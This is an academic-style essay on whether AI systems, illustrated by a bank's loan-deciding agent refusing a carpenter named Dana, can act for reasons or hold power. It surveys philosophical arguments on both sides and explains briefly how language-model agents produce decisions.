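# Can AI systems have reasons and exercise power of their own?

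## The question and the terms it needs

Whether an AI system can have reasons of its own, and whether it can exercise power, are questions for the philosophy of action and political philosophy. They have also become practical questions, because software now helps to decide who gets a loan, a visa, an organ transplant or parole. Some of this software runs on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. When such a system turns someone down, people say that it "decided" and that it "had its reasons". Some philosophers take this talk literally, while others treat it as shorthand for what the people who built or used the system did. They disagree partly about machines and partly because the words "reason", "agent" and "power" each have more than one meaning.

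### Dana's loan

Suppose Dana, a freelance carpenter, asks her bank for a loan to buy a van. The bank has put an AI agent in charge of small loans. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its outputs take effect in the world. The agent looks up Dana's account, refuses the application and sends her a letter with the one-line explanation "income too irregular". No employee reads the file before the letter goes out.

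Dana might ask whether her irregular income was the agent's reason for the refusal, or whether the agent only cited it and the refusal came about in some other way. She might also ask whether it was the bank, the company that trained the model, or the agent itself that exercised power over her.

### Reasons and causes

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. The phrase "counts in favour" comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports that most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. If Dana's income varies from month to month, and borrowers with variable incomes default more often, that is a normative reason for the bank to refuse her a loan. Ten years without a missed payment would be a reason to lend to her, and whether the bank ought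 to refuse depends on which reason is stronger.

A motivating reason is the consideration an agent actually acted on. It can be bad or even false. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity cannot favour any action, but it is still what he acts on. (Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood like this is a reason or only an apparent reason.) Similarly, if the agent in Dana's case misread her statements and her income is in fact steady, irregular income is not a normative reason to refuse her. It may still be what the agent acted on, if the agent acts on considerations at all.

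The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts explanatory reasons as a separate kind, because what explains an action may not be what the agent reasons about. The fact that Othello believes Desdemona is unfaithful explains the murder, but he reasons about her rather than about his own beliefs. A mere cause, such as a loose wire, produces an output without being anyone's reason for it. If a software fault turned every application without a phone number into a refusal, that fault would be a mere cause of Dana's letter.

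The difficult cases look like action but may lack a reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and who sees nothing good about doing so. He seems not to act for a reason, even if he does it reliably. Dana's agent might seem to be in the same position. But the example is relevant only if acting for a reason requires seeing something in favour of what one does, and some philosophers deny this. They argue that animals and small children act for reasons without being able to represent their actions as good.

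The letter does not establish why the agent refused Dana. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss Steve, whose loan application an opaque model has refused. LIME, a common method of explanation, fits a simple linear model that gives the same answer in Steve's case and takes the explanation from its coefficients, for example that he would have got the loan if his income had been higher by a certain amount. The coefficients would be different for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. Dana's explanation avoids this problem because it comes from the model that refused her, not from a linear approximation, but it can still fit the decision without having guided it. The same can happen with people. A judge's written opinion may not reveal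 why she reached her verdict, and an appeal court reviews the opinion anyway. Babic and colleagues conclude that people in Steve's position should get a justification, stated in normative reasons, instead of an explanation. That may be right as policy, but Dana could not learn the agent's reason from even a perfect justification of the refusal.

A better way to find out is to vary the facts and ask, for example, whether the agent would have approved Dana had her income been steady. This tests whether the system is reasons-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons and change what it does when they change. *Against Coercion* (2026), which takes the idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, holds that a weak form is enough for agency, so the system need not find the best action every time. But it must recognise reasons as well as change its behaviour. A thermostat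 changes what it does when the temperature changes, and nobody thinks it has grasped a reason for heating the room.

A prior question is whether the agent meant anything by "irregular". A thermometer reading means twenty degrees only because people interpret it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to intrinsic intentionality, which is meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that we must know what a system said before we can ask for its reason for saying it, and that what it said depends on factors outside the system. If the agent's words have only the meaning that Dana and the bank give them, someone who thinks reasons require intrinsic meaning will conclude that the agent has no reasons.

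### Two ways to bear reasons

"Bearer of reasons" can mean that there are reasons for a system to do something, as there might be a reason for the agent to approve Dana. It can also mean that the system acts for reasons. Dana's question about the letter uses the second sense, but the two may be connected.

Bernard Williams thought that someone has a normative reason to do a thing only if it is possible for them to do it for that reason. Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, defends this view against a counterexample by Mark Schroeder. In the example, Nate loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for him in the living room, which gives him a reason to go in. But as soon as anyone tells him about the party, it stops being a surprise, so it seems that he could never act for this reason. Sinclair adds an adviser, LeTrain, whom Nate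 rightly trusts and who tells him only that he has a reason to go in. Sinclair argues that when Nate then goes in, he does so for the reason that there is a party, even though he doesn't know about it. The argument is that LeTrain would have said nothing if there were no party, and that a chain of sound reasoning, begun by LeTrain and finished by Nate, leads from the party to Nate's action.

If Williams is right, a system that cannot act for reasons has none, so only the bank could have had a reason to approve Dana, not its agent. If he is wrong, there might be reasons for the agent to do things even though it could never act on them. Sinclair's reply lets someone else do part of the recognising, but Nate deliberates and forms his own intention. People dispute whether the loan agent does anything comparable, so the reply may not help a system that follows a lending policy without understanding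 why the bank adopted it.

### Agents, moral agents and tools

In one philosophical usage, calling an AI system an "agent" already answers the question, because agents act intentionally and we explain what they do by their beliefs, their desires and their capacity to act for reasons. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) refers to this tradition and infers that AI systems lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency, since they are not known to have such mental states. A less demanding usage, in which an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, leaves the question open. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, uses even the word "want" in a purely behavioural sense, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also does not require agents to have human-like mental states.

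In this thin sense, agency comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton break it into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected value to the available behaviours, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has some of these capacities, while a grain of sand in a current has none. The loan agent has more than the vacuum cleaner, but this implies nothing about whether it is conscious or has moral status.

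A moral agent is an agent that we can properly praise, blame and hold accountable for what it does. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on Daniel Dennett's description of computers as "intentional systems" and concludes that we can regard a machine as an intentional agent without holding it morally responsible. Chai and Railton assign responsibility for AI agents to the producer or the user, at least in the near term. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm is done through a machine and neither the machine nor any person can fairly be blamed for it.

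In an older, legal sense, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or body, the principal. A human loan officer is the bank's agent in this sense, whereas her calculator is a tool. The difference is how much the principal leaves undecided. If the bank's instruction is to refuse anyone whose monthly income varies by more than 30 per cent, a spreadsheet could apply it, and the bank has in effect decided Dana's case in advance. If the instruction is to lend to people who are likely to repay, something still has to work out whether Dana is one of them.

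### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about, whether or not it affects anyone else. "Power over" is the ability to affect another party's interests, options, beliefs or desires. The agent gives the bank power to handle thousands of applications overnight. The agent's refusal can also affect Dana in all four ways. She goes without the money, she loses the option of buying the van this year, and she may come to believe that no bank lends to freelancers and stop wanting to expand her business.

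So Dana was subject to power, and the dispute is about whose power it was. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) treats the use of AI to support loan decisions as an exercise of power by the people or organisations that use it. He allows that a system may itself exercise power if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. A person or body has effective control here if they can foresee, direct and stop what the system does in time for it to matter. Lazar adds that these conditions are quite different from those for moral agency or consciousness, so one can accept that the loan agent had power without thinking that it deserves blame.

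When a human officer refuses a loan, it is natural to say that both she and the bank have power over the applicant. So the fact that an AI system acts for a bank does not show that only the bank has power.

### How an AI agent produces an action

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model first assembles one long text from the bank's instructions, a description of the available tools and Dana's application. The network takes this text in and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, usually by the formula

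p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that the text so far ends in "Decision:" and that only three continuations matter, with the made-up scores 3.0 for "refuse", 1.6 for "approve" and 0.5 for "refer". At T = 1 their probabilities are about 75, 19 and 6 per cent. At T = 0.5 "refuse" rises to about 94 per cent.

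Next, the software selects a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the network computes new scores for the longer text. With random drawing at T = 1, about one run in four on the same file would not end in refusal. Those runs differ from Dana's because of the draw, which is a clear example of a mere cause. The question that bears on reasons is what made "refuse" so much more probable than "approve".

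The order of the tokens also matters. If the agent writes "refuse" first and "income too irregular" afterwards, the words of the explanation cannot have influenced the decision, although whatever in the network favoured refusal may also have produced the explanation. Many models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the words about income appear there, they are part of the input to the decision, but only an experiment can show whether the decision depends on them.

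The model also uses tools by producing text. To look up Dana's account, it writes the name of the lookup tool and her customer number in a set format. Ordinary software detects the format, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. After a few rounds, it writes a call to the tool that records decisions and sends letters. Chai and Railton describe the same pattern in an agent that, when someone asks it for a cinema ticket, checks showtimes and reviews, considers the person's preferences and buys the ticket without step-by-step prompting. The model only emits tokens, and a refusal takes effect because the bank's engineers have connected a certain string of tokens to the bank's systems.

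Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine which scores a given text produces. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the model thereby learns how people write about freelancers and credit risk. Further training, often on people's ratings of its answers, makes it follow instructions and avoid unwanted outputs. Training ordinarily takes place before Dana applies.

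Instructions change the text that the network processes without changing its weights. The bank, as developer of the loan service, writes standing instructions that give the agent its task, the lending policy and its limits. The user supplies the case, here Dana's form and bank statements. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of such systems, which are free mainly to choose sub-goals and plans. The phrase "income too irregular" might therefore come mainly from an association learned in pre-training, a line in the bank's policy or the figures in Dana's file. It would be easier to call it the agent's reason if it came mainly from Dana's figures than if it came mainly from pre-training. If it came mainly from the policy, it would be easier to call the refusal the bank's own act.

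### The four possible answers

Writers disagree about whether AI systems can have reasons. *Artificial Persons* (2026) credits the most advanced language models with considerable competence in judging and acting by moral norms, and suggests that if we can tell when a system is not acting from a given reason, we can probably tell when it is. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation produce outputs that mimic commitment to norms without the substance. Neither position settles who had power over Dana, because a system might act for reasons while the bank kept full control of it, or escape everyone's control without having any reasons. Whether a system has reasons and whether it has power are therefore separate questions, which together allow four answers.

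- Reasons and power: the agent refused Dana because of her irregular income, and at least some of the power over her was its own.
- Power without reasons: nothing was a reason for the agent, but it determined what Dana could do and nobody effectively controlled it.
- Reasons without power: the agent acted on Dana's income much as a loan officer might, but the bank kept effective control and so the power was the bank's.
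- Neither: the agent was an instrument, and only the people and organisations behind it had reasons or exercised power over Dana.

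## Arguments that AI systems have no reasons

Explainable AI is the field that develops tools for explaining what a model did, such as LIME, which fits a straight line to a refusal like Steve's. People often describe the results as the model's reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that this is a mistake because the models have no motivating reasons. Other writers reach similar conclusions by considering what it takes to assert something or to be responsible for one's actions. The arguments cover different machines, and some of them, even if sound, don't settle whether Dana's agent refused her for a reason.

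### Graff on motivating reasons

Philosophers have explained motivating reasons in two main ways, and Graff argues that AI fits neither:

1. On a causal or dispositional view, a motivating reason depends on states of the agent that cause it to act or dispose it to act. These states must ground a normative attitude, which means that the agent must in some way treat the consideration as counting for or against the act.
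2. It is unclear how any state of a black-box model, one whose workings people cannot follow, could ground such an attitude.
3. On an interpretive view, a reason explanation shows a decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective. This requires the decision-maker to have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.
4. Black-box models have no such concerns or beliefs.
5. So on neither view do these models have motivating reasons.

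Suppose a human loan officer had refused Dana. The officer believes that people with irregular incomes often default, and she wants to avoid defaults. On the causal view, this belief and desire make her refuse, and they give her a reason because she takes the irregular income to count against the loan. In a neural network, a high value at some internal unit might raise the score of "refuse" whenever deposits vary a lot. That value is a cause of the refusal, but it is hard to find anything in the network that amounts to taking the deposits to count against the loan. Without it, the network resembles Quinn's man, who turns on the radio but sees nothing good about doing so.

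*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) offers a candidate for reasons inside an AI system. It computes how strongly each neuron counts in favour of a given proposition, and it allows one neuron to figure in several concepts. Intervening on a neuron on this basis changes the model's output as expected. This goes further than LIME, whose linear approximation need not correspond to anything inside the model. But a neuron can push the output towards "refuse" without the model as a whole treating anything as a reason, just as the metal strip in a thermostat can switch on the heating without the thermostat doing so.

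Whether that is enough depends on what a normative attitude is. It might be just a stable disposition to give irregular income weight across many files, to weigh it against a clean payment record, and to drop it when a guarantor covers the loan. Experimenters can look for that disposition in a language model. If the attitude has to be a conscious judgement, no finding about neurons would settle whether a model has it. But then it is doubtful whether a driver who brakes for a cyclist without thinking has a reason either. Step 2 is only the claim that it is "unclear" how a model could have the attitude, which puts the burden of proof on the other side without showing that they can't meet it.

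On the interpretive view, anyone who gives a reason explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the cited factor mattered to the decision-maker. For a human officer, the answers soon reach something familiar, such as wanting to keep her job, but for a model that only sorts applications into good and bad risks, there is no further answer after "the income varied". Graff wrote about classification models and the tools that explain them, and the argument seems right for these.

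The argument is weaker for an agent like Dana's. The bank has told the agent in words to lend to people who are likely to repay, and if Dana asks why irregular income matters, the agent can write that people with irregular incomes miss more payments. Experiments would have to test whether such answers are accurate. The concern about repayment may be the bank's rather than the agent's, but a human officer also acts on the bank's concerns, and we accept that Dana's income was the officer's reason without checking whether the officer shares them. The officer also has a life outside the bank, which explains why she goes along with its policies. Opponents such as Zerilli, who starts from Dennett's idea of intentional systems, and Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, think that explanations by reasons can still fit AI systems.

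There is also a practical worry that talk of reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a model too much. When an officer tells Dana that irregular income was the reason for a decision, the officer comes under some pressure to treat the next irregular earner the same way or to say why not. A tool that reports a model's coefficients puts no such pressure on the model. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* opposes the common argument that, because human decisions are as opaque as algorithmic ones, the kinds of explanation we accept for human decisions should be good enough for AI.

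### Moral reasons and a shared form of life

In his Utrecht doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (March 2026), Graff finds that none of the main accounts of reasons convincingly settles whether AI systems can have moral reasons. The account he proposes, based on Wittgenstein, implies that no existing or foreseeable AI system has them, because none shares our form of life.

A form of life is, roughly, the background of shared activities and reactions that gives words and rules their sense. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two and writes 996, 998, 1000, then 1004, 1008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. The examples he learned from do not rule this out. The rest of us write 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

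Graff (2024) had already applied this thought to morality. Consider a care robot that has to decide whether to alert a patient's family. The right answer depends on whether the patient can decide for himself, on whether his relatives are overbearing, and on much else. A programmer could write a rule about families who show "appropriate concern", but would then need further rules for recognising it, since concern shows in tone of voice, in how often people visit and in countless other ways. The argument has roughly these steps:

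1. Reliable moral judgement requires a practical skill of noticing what matters in a situation, and no set of rules captures this skill.
2. Examples can teach the skill only to a learner who generalises from them as we do, and people do so because they share a form of life.
3. AI systems do not share it, so they may draw the wrong lesson from the right examples.
4. So we cannot trust them to judge well across a wide range of situations.

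A defender of language models can accept step 1, since these models do not work from a list of moral rules, but would dispute step 3. A large language model has learned from more writing about patients and their families than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people have corrected its answers in further training. If it then handles new cases as we would, that is some evidence that text carries enough of our form of life. Graff points out that a good record might be luck, so we also need signs of an underlying capacity, one of which, in people, is citing fitting moral reasons. This is weaker evidence of the capacity in a system that has learned from a vast number of people citing moral reasons.

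So there are grounds for caution about unusual cases, but the claim that a system has no moral reasons even when it judges correctly goes further. It is true only if having moral reasons partly consists in belonging to a community, not just in judging correctly. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* describes this community as one whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and adds that AI systems are not *fully* part of it. Small children are not full members either, and if membership comes in degrees, having moral reasons might too.

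This argument concerns moral reasons only. Dana's agent could be insensitive to the hardship that a refusal causes and still refuse because her income is irregular. Graff thinks it may be feasible, in limited domains, to build systems that respond to morally relevant features without having moral reasons. He has designed a formal model for such systems, numeric default logic, in which a reason is the premise of a rule that holds unless something defeats it, such as "if the income is irregular, refuse". Premises and rules both have numerical values, so the system can combine several reasons. He sketches how it could learn these values by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. He considers this a model of moral reasoning, and a system that runs it may still have no moral reasons of its own.

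### Assertion as commitment

Holding each other responsible is also central to an argument about speech. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker undertakes a commitment to defend the claim and to behave accordingly, and others may hold her to it.
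2. Only a moral agent, someone whom others can hold responsible, can undertake such a commitment.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines assert nothing, and their outputs do not in themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.

On Brandom's account, the meaning of a claim depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. If she doesn't see this, she hasn't grasped what "copper" means. Consequences for action matter too. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't really mean the words because the child has no idea that a fire is a reason to grab a favourite toy and flee.

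His best-known example is a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Because the squawks are reliable, we can infer that something red is nearby from the fact that the bird squawked, just as we could from a photocell reading. When a person tells us that a thing is red, we can use *what she said* as a premise to conclude that the thing is coloured and not green, and we can ask her to defend her claim. According to Brandom, the parrot labels red things but does not describe them. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs, like the squawks, may track the facts but have no conceptual content. On this view, the words "income too irregular" are like a meter reading, and nobody has given Dana a reason unless someone at the bank vouches for them.

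Sparrow and Flenady take premise 3 from what they describe as a near consensus, though the writers they quote hold it for different reasons. Deborah Johnson wrote in 2006 that computer systems have no mental states and that, even if some of their states counted as mental, they would have no intentions that arise from freedom. She concluded that they can never be moral agents. Carissa Véliz wrote in 2021 that algorithms are nothing but tools, for which the people who make and use them are fully responsible. Graff reads her as holding premise 3 because machines lack sentience. Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation is that we can hold something responsible only if it makes sense to say that it feels remorse or suffers punishment, and that we learn to tell real remorse from pretence by people's faces, bodies and voices. If someone said that a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would have no idea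 how to check. They admit that this explanation is controversial and say that their argument would work with any other ground for premise 3.

### ChatGPT and the red light

A language model can do much that the parrot cannot, such as write that red things are coloured and that nothing is red and green all over. Sparrow and Flenady concede in a note that ChatGPT sometimes gets such inferences right, but they answer that it cannot stop when a light turns red and that nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to stop.

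The remark about stopping was fair for a chatbot that only produced text for people to read, but it no longer holds for AI agents. A model connected to a vehicle's controls can output a command to brake. Dana's agent can write that an application needs a manager's approval and then forward the file to a manager instead of sending the letter. An agent that monitors a building could respond to a fire in ways that Brandom's two-year-old didn't know to, such as by reporting it, unlocking the doors and calling the fire brigade.

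This matters because part of Sparrow and Flenady's case depends on it. They wrote that a machine able to trace the connections between concepts would not refute them, so long as this ability trails off when it comes to practical commitments. In an agent, it need not trail off. The agent may write one thing and do another, as people sometimes do, but experimenters can measure how often this happens. The objection then depends on how well a particular system performs, and is no longer a general reason to deny it the concept "red".

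Their point about responsibility still holds. If Dana's agent sends the letter without the approval it said was necessary, the bank can change its instructions, retrain the model or switch it off, but it is hard to see how any of this would hold the agent to account. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a version of the point that would hold however much models improved. He argues that undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlement to speak, and where you bear the consequences. Because this position is not an ability, no test of abilities can detect it, and even a system that reported accurately on its own internal states would not have the position as a result.

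New evidence about models cannot undermine a view of this kind, but the view relies on premise 2 alone, which is open to doubt in two ways.

One doubt concerns the reason machines lack this standing. According to Brandom, a person's standing depends on other people's recognition. I may think I am a good chess player, but whether I have that status depends on whether players I regard as good recognize me as one. If so, it seems that a community could one day grant standing to machines. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this. Recognition would have to be mutual, so the machine would also have to accept other people's authority to correct it, and a sanction would have to leave it worse off. The claim that this could never happen requires either the argument about faces and remorse or Johnson's argument about freedom, and both are much more contentious than Brandom's account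 of assertion.

The other doubt is whether premise 2 bears on acting for a reason. Sparrow and Flenady argue about testimony, or what a machine's output entitles us to believe, but Dana asked what the agent acted on. Brandom would connect the two because he thinks actions, like assertions, are commitments. He also thinks non-human animals merely respond to stimuli. Someone who accepts this should also say that a dog that runs to the door at the sound of a key does not do so for a reason. Anyone who finds that implausible can accept that Dana's agent asserted nothing and still hold that it refused her because of her income.

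One can also reject the claim about content. *Making AI Intelligible* discusses a system that outputs that Lucie is high risk, and treats this output as a claim with content, for which Lucie is entitled to a justification. If factors outside a system can give its words content, the words can have content without the system being answerable for them. Sparrow and Flenady mention this book as an alternative to their view but do not reply to it.

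### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also treats commitment as the mark of responsible agency, but derives it from what goes on inside the agent. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
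3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and this capacity, so they lack free will in the relevant sense.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Step 1 rests on how we assign blame. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who knocks the friend over during an epileptic seizure, because the seizure expresses no commitment. Promising illustrates step 2. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to, can tell whether she has succeeded, and can later disown the promise. Her intention has to mean something to her, not only to observers.

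A thought and a thermometer reading illustrate the two kinds of intentionality. If you look into the yard and think there is a dog there, your thought is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets it, and if there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Most of the argument depends on step 4, the claim that a language model is like the thermometer.

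Keshet supports this with John Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding. In Searle's illustration, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of them. In a related argument, Stevan Harnad says that if a system learns words only through their relations to other words, nothing connects any of them to the world. He compares this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Many models now take in images and sound as well, but Keshet cites studies in which such models gave these inputs little weight and relied mainly on text.

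Neither argument is decisive. A standard reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. A reply to Harnad is that the figures an agent retrieves from Dana's account change when her deposits change, so at least some of its symbols are causally connected to what they are about. Searle and Harnad have answers to such replies, and philosophers have argued about them for decades. Keshet takes no position on what makes a state intrinsically meaningful, and allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. Step 4 is therefore difficult to check, because Keshet does not identify the physical feature that brains have and neural networks lack.

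Keshet's reply to functionalists has the same gap. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, not the material that realises it, so a network with the right internal organisation would have beliefs. Keshet replies that matching a person's input-output behaviour does not show that a system's states are meaningful to it. But functionalists do not claim that it does. Their view concerns how internal states cause one another and cause behaviour, and two systems can give the same outputs while differing completely inside. Answering them requires showing either that no internal organisation would be enough or that language models have the wrong one.

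The title is right that sampling, a random draw, is not choosing. The possibility that another run would have approved Dana does not give the agent free will. But if the engineers set the software to always take the most probable token, there is no draw, and the agent refuses her every time. So the draw cannot determine whether the agent acts for a reason.

The paper's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet writes that models learn by predicting the next token of human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pre-training, but developers do much of the further training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers by sampling, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. So the finished model does not simply reproduce the statistics of human writing. This does not prove that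 the model understands anything, but step 4 needs to be supported by an accurate account of how models are made.

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided it came from the right kind of process, typically one that responds to reasons. Keshet agrees but argues that language models fail this condition too, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they neither recognise reasons nor endorse what they write. But a system governed by correlations might still respond to reasons, just as a loan officer does even though her brain could be described entirely in terms of firing rates. Experiments could test whether the decisions of Dana's agent change with the relevant facts, which a description of its architecture does not settle. It is harder to test whether the agent recognises those facts as reasons, and Keshet's argument is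 stronger on this point.

The paper's best evidence about ownership is that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront them with it, and they have to live with what they said before. The run that refused Dana normally ends with her letter. Unless the software stores a record, nothing from that run carries over to the next applicant, so it is not clear what would own the commitment. Developers can add such records, though, and an agent could then at least consult its earlier decisions and correct them. Keshet would presumably say that consulting a record is not the same as regarding a decision as one's own.

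### How far each argument reaches

Even if Keshet's argument succeeds completely, it shows only that language models are not morally responsible. A four-year-old who hides a broken cup because she fears a scolding acts for a reason, though we would hardly blame her as we would an adult. Concluding that language models have no reasons requires the further claim that they do not respond to reasons at all, which Keshet's paper asserts in its reply to compatibilists.

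Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, uses Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agents to separate agency from moral responsibility. For List and Pettit, an agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two do not match. Dai thinks a capable language model can meet this definition, with its weights and activations as the representations and its prompt and fine-tuning as the goals. To be morally responsible, an agent must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. Dai accepts that a model might meet the first two conditions but argues that AI systems lack the required control, because a system that can represent a moral judgement may still be unable to act on it. She also draws on Charles Taylor's more demanding conception of agency,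 under which decisions must come from the agent's own desires and AI systems do not qualify as agents.

Since Dai wrote, tools have given some AI systems more control over outcomes. An agent that can itself approve or refuse Dana's loan has some control over whether Dana gets it, though it may have none over the lending policy.

Another argument concerns models trained on human ratings. *Agency and Architectural Limits* holds that an agent governed by norms must treat some acts as forbidden, whatever the benefit, and must be able to stop when it is about to commit one. Training on human ratings combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values into a single score, so a large enough gain on one can outweigh a loss on another. The paper concludes that such a model can follow rules but cannot be norm-responsive. It does not extend this conclusion to machines with a different architecture,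 and it sets consciousness aside. The argument's main weakness is that it assumes the trained model works the way its training did. An algorithm maximised the score during training, but the finished network only computes outputs from inputs, and training may have left it disposed to refuse certain requests whatever the benefit offered. The paper would call this disposition a trained-in rule and deny that it is a norm. The argument would then depend on the distinction between rules and norms instead of the claim about maximising.

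The table sets out what follows if each argument succeeds.

| Argument | What the system lacks | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Graff on motivating reasons | Reasons for its outputs | Black-box models |
| Graff on the form of life | Moral reasons only | Present and foreseeable AI systems |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Assertion; also acting for reasons, if actions are commitments as Brandom thinks | Every machine that is not a moral agent |
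| Fenoglio | Standing to make commitments | Language models of any ability, under present institutions |
| Keshet | Moral responsibility; also reasons, if the reply to compatibilists is right | Models that learn by predicting tokens and generate by sampling |
| *Agency and Architectural Limits* | The capacity to be governed by norms | Systems that optimisation fully determines |
| Dai | Moral responsibility, but not agency in List and Pettit's sense | AI systems without the relevant control |
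| Johnson | Moral agency | All computer systems, permanently |
| Véliz | Moral agency | Algorithms without sentience |

Of the arguments in this section, only Johnson's is meant to exclude every future computer, and it excludes them from moral agency. She claims that computers have no mental states. If she is right, they also cannot act for reasons on any view that requires beliefs and desires, but a functionalist would dispute her claim. Véliz's objection would not apply to a machine that became sentient.

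## Arguments that AI systems can act for reasons

Philosophers who think AI systems can have reasons disagree about what a system needs in order to have them. The least demanding account requires only that Dana's agent have a job to do, while the most demanding also requires that it stay the same agent from one application to the next. The undemanding accounts have trouble explaining why a thermostat does not have reasons too. The demanding ones mostly judge a system by its behaviour, and critics reply that a language model, having learned from human writing, may imitate the behaviour without having what normally produces it.

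### Reasons for smoke detectors

Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there can be normative reasons for things that aren't agents, contrary to what many philosophers assume. For example, there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when smoke reaches them and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey. If Watkins is right, Bernard Williams was wrong to tie having a reason to being able to act for it. Theories that explain reasons in terms of good reasoning also face a difficulty. On such a theory, smoke is a reason to raise the alarm because someone who reasoned well would go from noticing smoke to raising the alarm, but a smoke detector doesn't reason.

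The loan agent would need only a function, such as telling good credit risks from bad, to have reasons in this sense. Dana's ten years without a missed payment would then give the agent, and not only the bank, a reason to approve her.

One could reply that a detector's reasons are really ours. We want to wake up if the house is on fire, so we have a reason to install a detector that sounds, and "there is a reason for the detector to sound" is a short way of saying this. This reply is less convincing for the flytrap, which nobody designed and which itself benefits from closing. The loan agent is more like the detector, because the bank decides what it is for.

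Even if Watkins is right, it doesn't follow that a smoke detector ever acts for a reason. Suppose a short circuit sets one off during a fire. There was a reason for it to sound, but the smoke didn't cause it to sound. When smoke does set it off, the fact that counts in favour of the alarm also causes it, which is closer to acting for a reason. But a human lookout who shouts "fire" also takes the smoke to be a reason for shouting, and it is hard to see what in the detector could correspond to that.

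### The intentional stance

Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict what it does. We can predict some things by applying the laws of physics to their parts, and others by knowing how their designers meant them to work. We usually predict what people will do by treating them as rational and working out what they should do, given what they believe and want. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he thought it worked for some machines as well.

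Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli describes how the prediction works. Nobody at the board can follow the electrons or the millions of lines of code. But someone who assumes the machine knows the rules and wants to win can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top few. For Dennett, anything we can usefully predict this way in many different situations is an intentional system.

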